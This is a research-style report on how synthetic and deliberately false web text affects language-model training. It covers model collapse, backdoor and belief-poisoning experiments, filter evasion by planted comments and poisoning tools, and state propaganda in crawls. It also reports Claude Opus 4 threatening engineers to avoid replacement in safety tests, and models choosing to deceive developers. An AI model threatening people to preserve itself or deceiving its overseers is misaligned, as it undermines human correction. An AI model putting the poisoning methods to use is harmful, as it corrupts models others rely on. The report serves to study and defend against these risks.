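Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so even the "real" data was synthetic. The table gives the loss $L$ on held-out stories, where lower is better.

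| Model | First generation | Fourth, accumulating | Fourth, replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million weights | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| The same, with low-temperature sampling | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Llama 2, 12 million weights | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42 million weights | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 126 million weights | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

Low temperature makes a model choose likely words more often, and the second row shows how much faster this degrades a sequence of models trained only on machine-written text. The intermediate case again fell in between, with the small GPT-2 model reaching 2.18 by the fourth generation.

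Loss fell under accumulation, but the accumulating models also trained for longer because their datasets grew, so the improvement doesn't show that the synthetic stories taught them much. In a version of the experiment with a fifth of the stories, four accumulated generations reduced the loss from 2.56 to 2.28, while training on the original stories three times over reduced it to 1.99.

An image model that generated celebrity faces kept getting slowly worse even with accumulated data. Its pictures still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear. Average error can therefore stay limited while less common features disappear.

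### Can 1% of synthetic text do harm?

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) argues that a synthetic share as small as 1% can cause collapse, meaning that beyond some point, adding more data no longer improves the model. Its theory also uses regression, but with a single round of training on a mixture of real and synthetic data.

Suppose a share $p$ of the data is synthetic and follows slightly wrong coefficients. With plenty of data, the fit settles on a weighted average of the right and wrong coefficients, so it is off by $p$ times the difference between them. The extra squared error is therefore

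$$\text{extra error} \approx p^2 \times m$$

where $m$ measures the mismatch between synthetic and real data. More data reduces ordinary sampling error but leaves this term unchanged, so it becomes a floor.

The formula implies that harm rises with the square of the synthetic share, which makes the 1% claim less alarming than it sounds. The floor is one ten-thousandth of the mismatch at a 1% share, a hundredth at 10%, and a quarter at 50%. If the mismatch is as large as the noise in the data, a 1% share adds as much error as ordinary sampling only when there are about 10,000 data points per input variable. For a 10% share, the figure is about 100.

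Dohmatob and colleagues also find that a significant mismatch generally harms larger models more, until the model has more adjustable weights than there are data points. Beyond that point, extra size may reduce the harm without removing it. They report that experiments with GPT-2 models trained on short stories support these findings.

Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data as any training data whose distribution differs from that of the test data, whether or not a machine wrote it. Under that definition, Victorian novels would be synthetic data for a model tested on today's news. Their argument depends on the assumption that the mismatch is systematic and harmful, with no compensating advantage.

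The two regression results are compatible. Gerstgrasser and colleagues show that error need not grow without limit, and Dohmatob and colleagues show that it may stop falling. Even a halt in improvement matters to AI developers, because they spend heavily on larger datasets expecting models to keep improving.

### Eight meanings of collapse

Much of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Under three of them, a model collapses when its average error rises catastrophically, rises at all, or grows without limit. Four concern the range of a model's output: its variance shrinks to nothing, distinct groups merge or vanish, rare cases disappear, or the model starts to produce things that never occurred in the real data. The eighth defines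 collapse as a change in how much a model gains from more data.

Researchers who define model collapse differently can draw opposite conclusions from the same graph. In one experiment with a face generator, error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said collapse had been avoided because error had stopped rising. The OPT-125M experiment is also ambiguous. In the 2023 version, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, perplexity rose, fell slightly and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They think this counts as collapse only because the later models began to write things the original never would have.

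Schaeffer and colleagues then ask which forms of collapse are likely given how companies pretrain large models. Datasets are growing. Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for its first Llama model and 15 trillion for Llama 3. Filters are improving, and new synthetic text is added to the old human text without replacing it. Under these conditions, Schaeffer and colleagues do not expect average error to rise catastrophically or without limit.

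They also estimate that total collapse in the simple copying process would take a number of rounds proportional to the dataset's size multiplied by its entropy, a measure of variety. For a dataset as large as all public text, they calculate that developers could train trillions of models before noticing anything.

But rare items disappear long before total collapse. Suresh and colleagues estimate that a word that occurs five times would be gone after a handful of rounds of pure copying, however large the rest of the corpus is. Schaeffer and colleagues also predict that models will lose some rare material, though they cannot say how much or how quickly, and they note that the harm often falls on minority groups.

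Their paper is not fully independent of the accumulation result, since Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo worked on both. Its assumption that companies train on all accumulated data is also uncertain, because they discard most of each crawl. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a more realistic version in which each model trains on a sample of the accumulated data. Error appears to level off in that version too, but nobody had proved that it must.

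The dispute continues. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) says that a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse and that researchers generally consider collapse irreversible. It is irreversible in a closed loop where the original data no longer exist, but a developer who still has a crawl from 2021 can go back to it.

### Many models and hidden losses

Early theory mostly dealt with one model training on its own output, but text on the web comes from many models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) considers developers who unintentionally train on one another's output.

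Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, give a general condition for collapse when models learn from one another. A model is unstable if it keeps training on model output but never learns, directly or through other models, from a fixed source such as human text. Unstable models collapse, and so do the models that learn from them. In one of their examples, a model with a reliable source still collapses because it also learns from a model that trains only on its own output.

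This is fairly good news for the web. Large developers all collect human text along with one another's output, so each has a path to a reliable source, and error should stay under control over any number of training rounds. The condition does not show how large the error will be once it settles. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion using a simple statistical model of language. In that model, training only on synthetic data always leads to collapse, but when the data include real text, developers can limit the drift by restricting the amount of synthetic text.

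Even when a rare category seems to survive, its content may be changing. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) repeatedly trained small image models on a mixture of real clothing pictures and pictures from the previous model, some of them deliberately distorted. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, which were the rare category. But the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share, and the classifier was counting other items as bags in their place.

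Each model in the main experiments trained on only 128 examples, so the numerical results don't apply to language models, but the measurement problem probably does. For example, counting how often a corpus mentions a rare disease would not show whether it still contained accurate descriptions of the disease.

### Synthetic text that developers choose

Developers also put synthetic text into their training data on purpose. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a fully synthetic training recipe. This seems to conflict with the theory that any share of synthetic text does harm. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of that theory, training more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion weights on up to 200 billion tokens. The human-written text came from unfiltered English pages in Common Crawl. An open model, Mistral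 7B, produced three kinds of synthetic text: web pages rewritten in clear, encyclopedia-like prose, pages rewritten as questions and answers, and new "textbooks" on topics taken from the crawl.

Kang and colleagues found that, at larger data sizes, models trained on one third machine-rewritten text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Models trained only on rewritten text did no better than those trained only on ordinary web text.

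Training on textbooks was riskier. Models trained only on textbooks did notably worse than models trained on the plain crawl, and models trained on a mixture with two thirds textbooks also did worse. Models trained on a mixture with one third textbooks did better, but only after about 20 billion tokens.

The best share of encyclopedia-style text was about 30% at every size tested, but this figure is imprecise because the finer search tried 20% and 50% and nothing in between. For question-and-answer text, the best share fell from about 50% in small runs to about 30% in large ones. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small runs and grew with scale. A more powerful model did not necessarily write better training text, since pages rewritten by a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights were no more useful than those from one with 8 billion, and sometimes less.

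| Text | Best share of the mixture | Result when used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pages rewritten in encyclopedia style | about 30% | no better than ordinary web text |
| Pages rewritten as questions and answers | about 50% in small runs, 30% in large ones | no better than ordinary web text |
| New textbooks | often under 5% in small runs, more in large ones | notably worse |

These results show that training on synthetic text does not always make a model worse. The best share of synthetic text depends on the kind of text, the size of the model and the amount of data, so no single curve relates that share to harm.

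The benefit probably comes partly from cleaning, since rewriting makes messy, unfiltered web pages coherent while keeping much of what a person originally wrote. A developer who already filters carefully might gain less. Kang and colleagues measured only loss, over a single round of training, so they did not test whether the models became less accurate or what would happen after several generations.

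A developer who rewrites web pages for training chooses the sources, the instructions and the proportion, knows which documents are synthetic, and can remove them if results get worse. Developers have none of these controls over synthetic text collected in a crawl. A clinic or a spam network, for example, produced it for its own purposes, often without human source text, and nobody has labelled it. Some of it may resemble the useful rewritten pages and some the less useful textbooks, but no one has measured the mixture.

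### The missing experiment, and what filters do

No published experiment seems to have compared models pretrained on real AI-written web pages with models pretrained on similar human-written pages. All the experiments above used text that researchers had generated for the purpose. A direct test would take a recent crawl, match AI-written and human-written pages by topic, language and length, and train otherwise identical models on different proportions of each. It would also need to test the models' rare knowledge separately. AI-text detectors would limit its accuracy, since they miss much of the text from newer models.

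The closest test so far is by Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*. They fine-tuned a model on text they deliberately contaminated with machine writing and found no loss of accuracy from the contamination. They caution that the experiment was small and that none of the text came from repeated generations.

The paper's main contribution is a way to screen a whole corpus before training by comparing it with a sample of older human text on three measures: variety of vocabulary, how quickly rare word sequences thin out, and how similar three small language models' scores are for the text's predictability. Judging many documents together lets individual errors average out.

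However, filters can mistake legal documents, medical notes and computer code for machine writing, because these texts are naturally repetitive. In the first version of SynthSentry, false alarms were four times as common as intended, though better calibration brought them close to the target. Myakala and colleagues also warn that developers who remove more text than is synthetic may discard useful material. If that material is specialised, filtering will cause the same loss of rare cases that it was supposed to prevent.

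Ordinary quality filters remove some synthetic text, mainly when it reads badly. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tracked pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of machine-made pages. The filters used to build FineWeb, a public training corpus drawn from Common Crawl, kept 3% of the archived maze pages. A search of more than 443 million FineWeb documents found one Nepenthes page.

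Filters reduce the amount of synthetic material in training data, but they mostly remove nonsense and let fluent, plausible material through. Filters for a corpus of computer code kept 93.6% of the code from another such tool, Poison Fountain, although 66.5% of the audited code had defects. The machine-written sites that He and Govindan counted had also passed a standard quality filter.

### Leading models kept improving

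The best AI models kept improving through 2026, while the synthetic share of Common Crawl pages containing text rose to about a quarter. This is strong evidence against the prediction that AI text on the web would quickly make new models useless.

The continued improvement of new models is weak evidence that machine-written text does no harm. Developers filter their data, keep web crawls from before ChatGPT, and add synthetic text of their own choosing. They also spend far more on computing power with each generation, and much of the recent progress comes from training done after pretraining. Any of these could hide the harm, and nobody knows how good the same models would have been with a cleaner crawl.

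Overall test scores are also a poor way to detect the harm that theory and experiments suggest is most likely. A model could lose words from a language with few written pages while its average score rose because it got better at mathematics and programming.

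## How much harm can deliberately false content do to a model?

A few hundred documents can teach a model a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular phrase. Changing what a model tells ordinary users takes more repetition, and later training can undo much of the change. Researchers have shown both effects through data poisoning, which means placing material in training data to change how a model behaves. There is much less evidence that false pages on the real web have changed a commercial model. In many of the best-known cases, a chatbot looked up a false page while answering a question, which does not change the model itself.

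### Why 250 documents can be enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training corpus to create a backdoor, which is a behaviour that a trigger sets off. In this case, the model was trained to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100.

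The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no real difference to the attack. The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model, with 600 million weights, and 0.00016% for the largest, with 13 billion. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%, which would be about 7,000 documents of this length for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest.

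Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The pattern also held when they fine-tuned a finished chatbot to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

A fixed count is awkward for regulation modelled on water quality. Many water standards limit a pollutant's concentration because a river dilutes what enters it, but dilution gives no such protection against a backdoor. Suppose a regulator allowed one poisoned document per million pages. A monthly Common Crawl release holds roughly 2 billion pages, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's digital forensics group, so it could contain 2,000 poisoned documents and still comply. The surveys described earlier could not be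 used to check such a limit, because their estimates are uncertain by several percentage points. One person can also write 250 documents, so a backdoor may come from a single well-hidden source rather than thousands of small ones.

Concentration does matter for a different kind of damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures how much worse a model predicts clean text after random corruption of a share $\epsilon$ of its training tokens. The relative rise in perplexity roughly follows a power law:

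$$\Delta(\epsilon) \approx C\,\epsilon^{a}$$

Here $C$ and $a$ are fitted values that change during training. Adding clean text lowers $\epsilon$ and so reduces the damage. A limit on the share of junk in a corpus could therefore protect a model's general quality without addressing backdoors.

The figure of 250 does not apply to false beliefs. Ordinary web pages do not use the secret trigger phrase, so nothing else in the corpus contradicts the poisoned documents, whereas thousands of accurate pages contradict a false claim about a vaccine. Souly and colleagues also tested only a few simple backdoors and did not check whether these would survive the safety training given to commercial models. When they continued pretraining on clean text, the language-switching backdoor gradually weakened.

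### Changing a model's everyday answers

False claims need no trigger, so they can affect anyone who asks about the subject. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. In one experiment, the poisoned text praised one brand over another or reversed a fact, such as Texas being larger than California. They then trained the models as chatbots in the usual way, on example conversations (instruction tuning) and on pairs of better and worse answers.

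The false beliefs and two of the three backdoors were still measurable afterwards. The third backdoor, meant to stop the model from refusing harmful requests, did not last. But 0.1% of this corpus is 100 million tokens, over 200 times as much poisoned text as in the 250 documents.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested smaller amounts. They added short questions and answers that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer's vaccine over Moderna's. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured name than to the same sentence praising the rival. The clean models did so slightly more than half the time. The table shows how far this rate rose when 0.1% of the training tokens were poisoned.

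| Model size (weights) | Rise before instruction tuning | Rise after instruction tuning | Share of effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Instruction tuning removed more of the effect in the larger models, but it would be risky to assume that the effect vanishes in commercial models, which have far more than 1.3 billion weights. With 20 test questions per pair of names, the gap between 0.9 and 2.6 points may be noise. Zhang and colleagues also still found an effect in larger models, using a different mix of poisoned text and later training.

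The results also hint that the amount of poisoned text matters more than its share, even without a trigger. A 65-million-weight model with 0.01% poisoned text and a 709-million-weight model with 0.001% were each trained on roughly 270,000 poisoned tokens. Their preferences shifted by similar amounts before instruction tuning, 9.5 and 11.1 points. With a share of 0.01%, the larger model was trained on about ten times as many poisoned tokens as the smaller one, and its preferences shifted by 17.6 points. Graf and colleagues did not design the experiment to separate amount from share, so this is only suggestive.

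A false answer does not always lead to a false decision. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) gave eight existing models extra training on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. Matching control models were trained on the true capitals. When tested directly, the misled models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. Each model then answered yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick the capital from eight cards. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often for the misled models than for the control models.

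However, the misled models also made other mistakes in the game. Accuracy fell in all eight, by 3.3 to 26.4 points, because a mixture of true and false answers can point to a third city. Some countries' false capitals came up more often in the game even though the model still preferred the true capital when tested directly. A developer who checks a model only by asking it for facts could therefore overestimate the harm or miss it.

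Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people over fire-related matters and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. Models trained on the false posts produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 for models trained on corrected posts and 1 of 36 for models trained on neutral text. Most of the prompts did not mention arson.

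The models often repeated the story without the number. In a further test, posts that gave the correct figure of 24 but kept the misleading wording still led models to claim that arrests had been made. A rule that checked only figures would have allowed those posts. However, the experiment tested concentrated exposure. The 100 passages made up 1.76% of a short round of extra training, and few single claims come close to that share of a pretraining corpus.

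### Medical falsehoods can escape general tests

Clinical models may be especially exposed. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, a case study on breast cancer, points to these models' reliance on public text and to researchers' habit of sharing trained weights, which can make one corrupted model the starting point for several others.

A standard benchmark may not reveal that a model has been trained on false content. Tian and Rizoiu trained a 9-billion-weight model on a falsehood about the spleen and gave it a general test with 14,042 questions. The model scored 8 points below the original, but only 0.2 points below a model that had received the same training with the true fact, so the extra training rather than the falsehood caused nearly all of the loss.

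These experiments do not show how many false medical pages it would take to mislead a chatbot that doctors or patients use. The vaccine comparison by Graf and colleagues comes closest to testing ordinary web content, but they averaged its results with those for cars and aircraft. The comparison also tested a preference between two vaccines, which is less dangerous than a false dose, for example.

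### How much false content survives the filters?

Most text on the web never reaches a model, so the experiments above say little about risk until someone estimates how much false content gets through. Graf and colleagues made such an estimate for comment sections, where people can add text to websites they do not own. They posted nothing on live sites. Instead, they replaced existing comments in saved copies of web pages and ran the pages through the pipeline for Dolma 3, an open training corpus. They multiplied three probabilities:

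$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013 = 0.13\%$$

The first number is the share of pages in a sample of 181,857 Common Crawl pages that had a detectable comment section. The second is the share of planted comments that remained after extraction software reduced the page to plain text. The third is the share of the remaining pages that passed the rule-based, language and quality filters.

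The result is the chance that an attempt to plant a comment on a random page would succeed, not the amount of poisoned text on the web. Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% exceeds Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3 (0.067%). But an attacker would reach 0.13% only by commenting on every page that allows it.

For 250 poisoned comments to survive, someone would have to try to post on about 190,000 pages, which the team considers feasible with automation. Even then, the comments might not implant a backdoor. They averaged about 38 words, whereas the documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments have the same effect. The attack may also require more pages than estimated, because some sites block automated posting in ways that can't be seen in a saved page. Developers with stricter filters would let fewer comments through.

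The filters did not seem to detect the planted text. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted comments, a difference the team did not consider significant. Much of the loss was unrelated to the comments. For example, the language filter kept only 40% of the pages that reached it, because the pipeline was collecting English text.

Some developers now have a model rewrite web pages before training, as the previous section described. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims about brands and products. Rewriting models are good at tidying up odd text, but nothing in the task particularly leads them to remove fluent falsehoods.

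Developers could remove comments before training, or filter them separately from the main article. Websites could help by requiring people to log in before posting. A large share of pages with comments run on a few platforms, such as WordPress, so changing those platforms' default settings could protect many small sites.

### Tools that site owners use against crawlers

Some false content comes from people who object to AI training. *Anti-AI in the Wild* identified 3,312 actions against AI that people discussed or reported on Reddit. Data poisoning accounted for only 4.6% of the actions in communities devoted to the dispute over AI. Other actions included blocking crawlers and "cloaking" images (altering them slightly so that models learn the wrong thing).

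The researchers tracked the output of two kinds of tool. A tarpit, such as the Nepenthes maze, wastes a crawler's time. A poisoning service, such as Poison Fountain, supplies fluent text and code with deliberate errors, which website owners can serve to crawlers in place of their real pages.

Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three deployments of such tools: 495 from a Nepenthes maze, 55 from a blogger's home-made tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain. This is a minimum, since the team counted only tools whose addresses Reddit users had disclosed, but it is still tiny compared with the billions of pages in the archive. The tools' own developers ran all three deployments.

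Poison Fountain's output is harder to filter than a maze of nonsense. Its code passed the filters mentioned in the previous section almost as often as ordinary GitHub code (93.6% against 95.0%), although three reviewers found defects in most of the samples they checked, such as broken logic or calls to nonexistent functions. Those filters come from StarCoder2, a code-writing model whose developers took code from public repositories, not web crawls, so this result matters only if someone uploads the faulty code to a repository.

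The prose filters gave very different results depending on the corpus they were built for. The table shows the share of documents that passed the filters for three public corpora.

| Documents | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text imitates technical documentation, and FineWeb's filters removed it mainly because of that format. They removed genuine documentation even more often. Ordinary pages did poorly against the filters partly because most were not in English.

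Checking documents for errors would be a better test, but the researchers could not automate it reliably. They asked six language models to find the defects and compared their answers with the reviewers' labels. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, the models scored between 0.16 and 0.57, while the human reviewers scored 0.92 among themselves.

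Nobody trained a model on this output, so its harm is unknown. The 14 Poison Fountain documents contain assorted errors, most of which would have to compete with correct code elsewhere in the corpus. A website owner may use these tools defensively, wanting to punish a large AI company, but the false content can also harm others because Common Crawl gives its archive to everyone, including universities and small developers with fewer resources for filtering.

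### Pravda and other state-linked networks

The Pravda network, also known as Portal Kombat, consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Researchers suspect that the network publishes mainly for crawlers, a tactic some call "LLM grooming". Its articles may enter the training data and change a model's weights, or a chatbot may find an article during a live web search and use it in an answer. The chatbot's operator can immediately block a website from live searches, but undoing the effects of training is far harder.

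**Effects on trained models.** DFRLab found 37 of Pravda's English-language articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. It could not test whether models had learned from them, because the large open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on data only up to December 2023. Instead, it tested older propaganda by giving the model the opening of an article and checking whether the model could continue the text.

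The model reproduced most of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times in 2023. But the model could not reproduce any articles from another Russian site, although the archive contained nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. A text's presence in a crawl is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned it.

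DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised" and that Pravda's articles will almost certainly skew future models. The evidence for this is thin. A model that can recite an article does not necessarily repeat its claims when a user asks about the subject. DFRLab also cites the finding about 250 documents, but that study tested whether a trigger phrase could make a model produce gibberish, not whether documents could change the political opinions it expresses.

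Better evidence comes from China. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, collected about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus derived largely from Common Crawl, for long overlaps with these articles. They found overlaps in 3.1 million documents (1.64%), about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

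Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread to other websites, so a list of banned domains would miss most of them. Blocking Pravda's own sites, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes for a European model, has a limited effect for the same reason.

To test whether state-scripted text changes a model, Waight and colleagues gave the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 extra training on Chinese documents. After it was trained on 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news on the same subjects and a random sample of Chinese web pages had weaker effects. The original model had been trained on little Chinese text, which probably made its answers easier to shift.

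Evidence on commercial models is less direct. They completed distinctive phrases from state media 3% to 10% of the time, and GPT-3.5 gave more favourable answers about Chinese politics in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries with a largely national language, chatbots described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Other differences between languages could explain some of this, and Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of their six studies is decisive alone.

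Much of this material is slanted but not provably false, and the state probably wrote it for its own citizens. It only partly fits the definition of deliberately false content, but it is the best evidence that ordinary state publishing can influence a model.

**Effects on live search.** Audits of chatbots have produced very different results:

- In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network in about a third of their answers.
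- Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found little evidence of grooming. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites, according to figures quoted by the University of Technology Sydney (2025).
- The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. About one in six supported or amplified the claims, while 52% rebutted them, as InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports.
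- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers each.

The choice of questions probably explains much of the spread in results. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) deliberately picked topics that mainstream media had barely covered, which researchers call data voids. When a chatbot searches for such a topic, the propaganda site may be the only result. Alyukov and colleagues also attribute the references they found to data voids. If they are right, publishing reliable articles on neglected topics could help as much as removing false ones.

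These percentages don't measure how much a model learned in training, since a chatbot with web search can repeat a claim that its weights do not contain. Propagandists seem to want to influence both what models learn and what chatbots find through search. According to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), Bloomberg obtained 73 documents from Russia's Social Design Agency, including a plan to influence search engines and chatbots with about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany. The agency's planned network also included imitation encyclopedias, at least three of which went online before their hosting company blocked them.

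### Can honest writing about AI be a pollutant?

In safety tests, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers when told that they might replace it. Euronews (2026) reported that the company now believes this behaviour originated in internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. Such text includes novels, film summaries, news reports and research on AI safety. People wrote much of it without intending to deceive anyone.

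*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by pretraining four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on different mixtures of text. The first model was trained on ordinary web text. The second was trained on the same text with most writing about AI removed, using a filter that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

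Each model then answered two sets of questions about what an AI assistant would do in a difficult situation, choosing between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as deceiving its developers. The added documents described situations like those in the first set, but the team wrote none for the second.

| Training text | Harmful choices, first set | Harmful choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
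| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI seems to have made harmful choices more common. But the filter also removed neutral discussion of AI, so the experiment cannot show that the negative stories were responsible. Adding more of those stories had only a small effect on the first set of questions and none on the second.

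The results were more mixed after instruction tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text made harmful choices 34% of the time on the first set of questions, compared with 9% for the model that had read about well-behaved AI. But the model that had read extra stories of bad behaviour also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct later. All the questions were multiple choice, so the results may not predict what a model would do on a real task.

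This case is difficult for any definition of pollution. Defining pollution as any text that makes a model behave worse would include novels about rogue computers and accurate warnings from safety researchers. A charge or a limit on such writing would restrict legitimate speech for the convenience of AI developers. A definition that covers all machine-written text would include the stories that reduced harmful choices from 45% to 9%. Developers can add such stories themselves without asking novelists or researchers to change anything, and in this experiment doing so lowered average performance on general tests by at most 4 percentage points.

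## Who bears the cost, and would the market correct it?

People who publish synthetic text bear little or none of any damage it does to later models, so ordinary market incentives will not fully correct it. Developers have good reason to protect their own training data, but nobody knows how much damage remains after they do. Some economists worry more that AI may reduce the amount of new writing people publish.

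### Who gains and who loses

| Party | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Providers that sell text generators | Fees from users | Poorer or costlier training data, if they also train new models |
| Users who publish generated text | Cheap text, and income from adverts or sales | Almost nothing from its effect on training |
| Publishers of human writing | Cheaper drafts and translations | Visitors and income |
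| Platforms that host posts | More posts at little cost | Readers' attention, if posts become repetitive |
| Developers who train later models | Some useful synthetic text | Filtering costs and poorer data |
| The public | Cheap text and capable chatbots | Possibly less accurate or less varied answers, and fewer original sources |

One company can appear in several rows. Google, for example, sells a text generator, runs YouTube and trains new models.

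Chatbot users have little reason to think about how their text might affect later training. UCLA Anderson Review describes a working paper by Francisco Castro, Jian Gao and Sébastien Martin about people who save time by accepting a chatbot's first answer. Each settles for slightly bland text, but if later models learn from it, everyone's answers become blander.

### An example with five developers

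Suppose five equally large companies sell chatbots and train new models on the same web crawl. One company's chatbot writes a large batch of articles for website owners. The company makes a profit of $3 million, and the website owners make $2 million from advertising. The articles then cost each of the five companies $2 million in extra filtering and poorer data.

| | Gain | Loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
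| The provider | $3 million | $2 million | +$1 million |
| The website owners | $2 million | 0 | +$2 million |
| The other four developers | 0 | $8 million | −$8 million |
| Total | $5 million | $10 million | −$5 million |

The provider bears only one fifth of the developers' $10 million loss, so it still profits and has no reason to stop. The website owners train no models, so they bear none of the loss. If the provider were the only developer, it would bear the full $10 million and would either refuse the work or charge much more for it.

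Even one fifth may be too high. A provider can keep a record of what its own chatbot wrote and remove matching pages from its next crawl, which its rivals cannot do. The example also leaves out harm to the public. If later models give worse answers and customers don't notice, the customers bear that harm at no loss to the developers.

Five companies could in principle agree to limit the damage they do to one another, but they could hardly do the same with millions of website owners or with everyone who runs a freely downloadable model.

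The $10 million figure is invented, and no real estimate can replace it until someone runs the missing experiment described earlier. The loss could be small if filters cheaply remove the harmful pages. Useful synthetic text, such as the museum's accurate translation, could even benefit other developers.

### Cai's model: from AI use to data quality and back

The most detailed economic model of this problem comes from Cai (2026), in *Generative AI and Data Quality*. It covers all kinds of production, with writing as one case, and it works in five steps:

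1. Every firm tries to match a target that keeps changing, such as the style of coat that customers want this year. The further a firm's product is from the target, the less it is worth.
2. Each firm either employs a person or pays for AI. The person relies on fresh observations, such as conversations with customers. The AI relies mainly on the record of everything firms made in the past, plus a few fresh observations of its own.
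3. Each new product joins the record. A person's coat reveals what that person observed, whereas an AI's coat mostly repeats what the record already contained.
4. When AI becomes cheaper, more firms use it, so the record gains less new information. Meanwhile the old information goes out of date because tastes keep changing.
5. The AI then predicts less accurately, and some firms go back to employing people.

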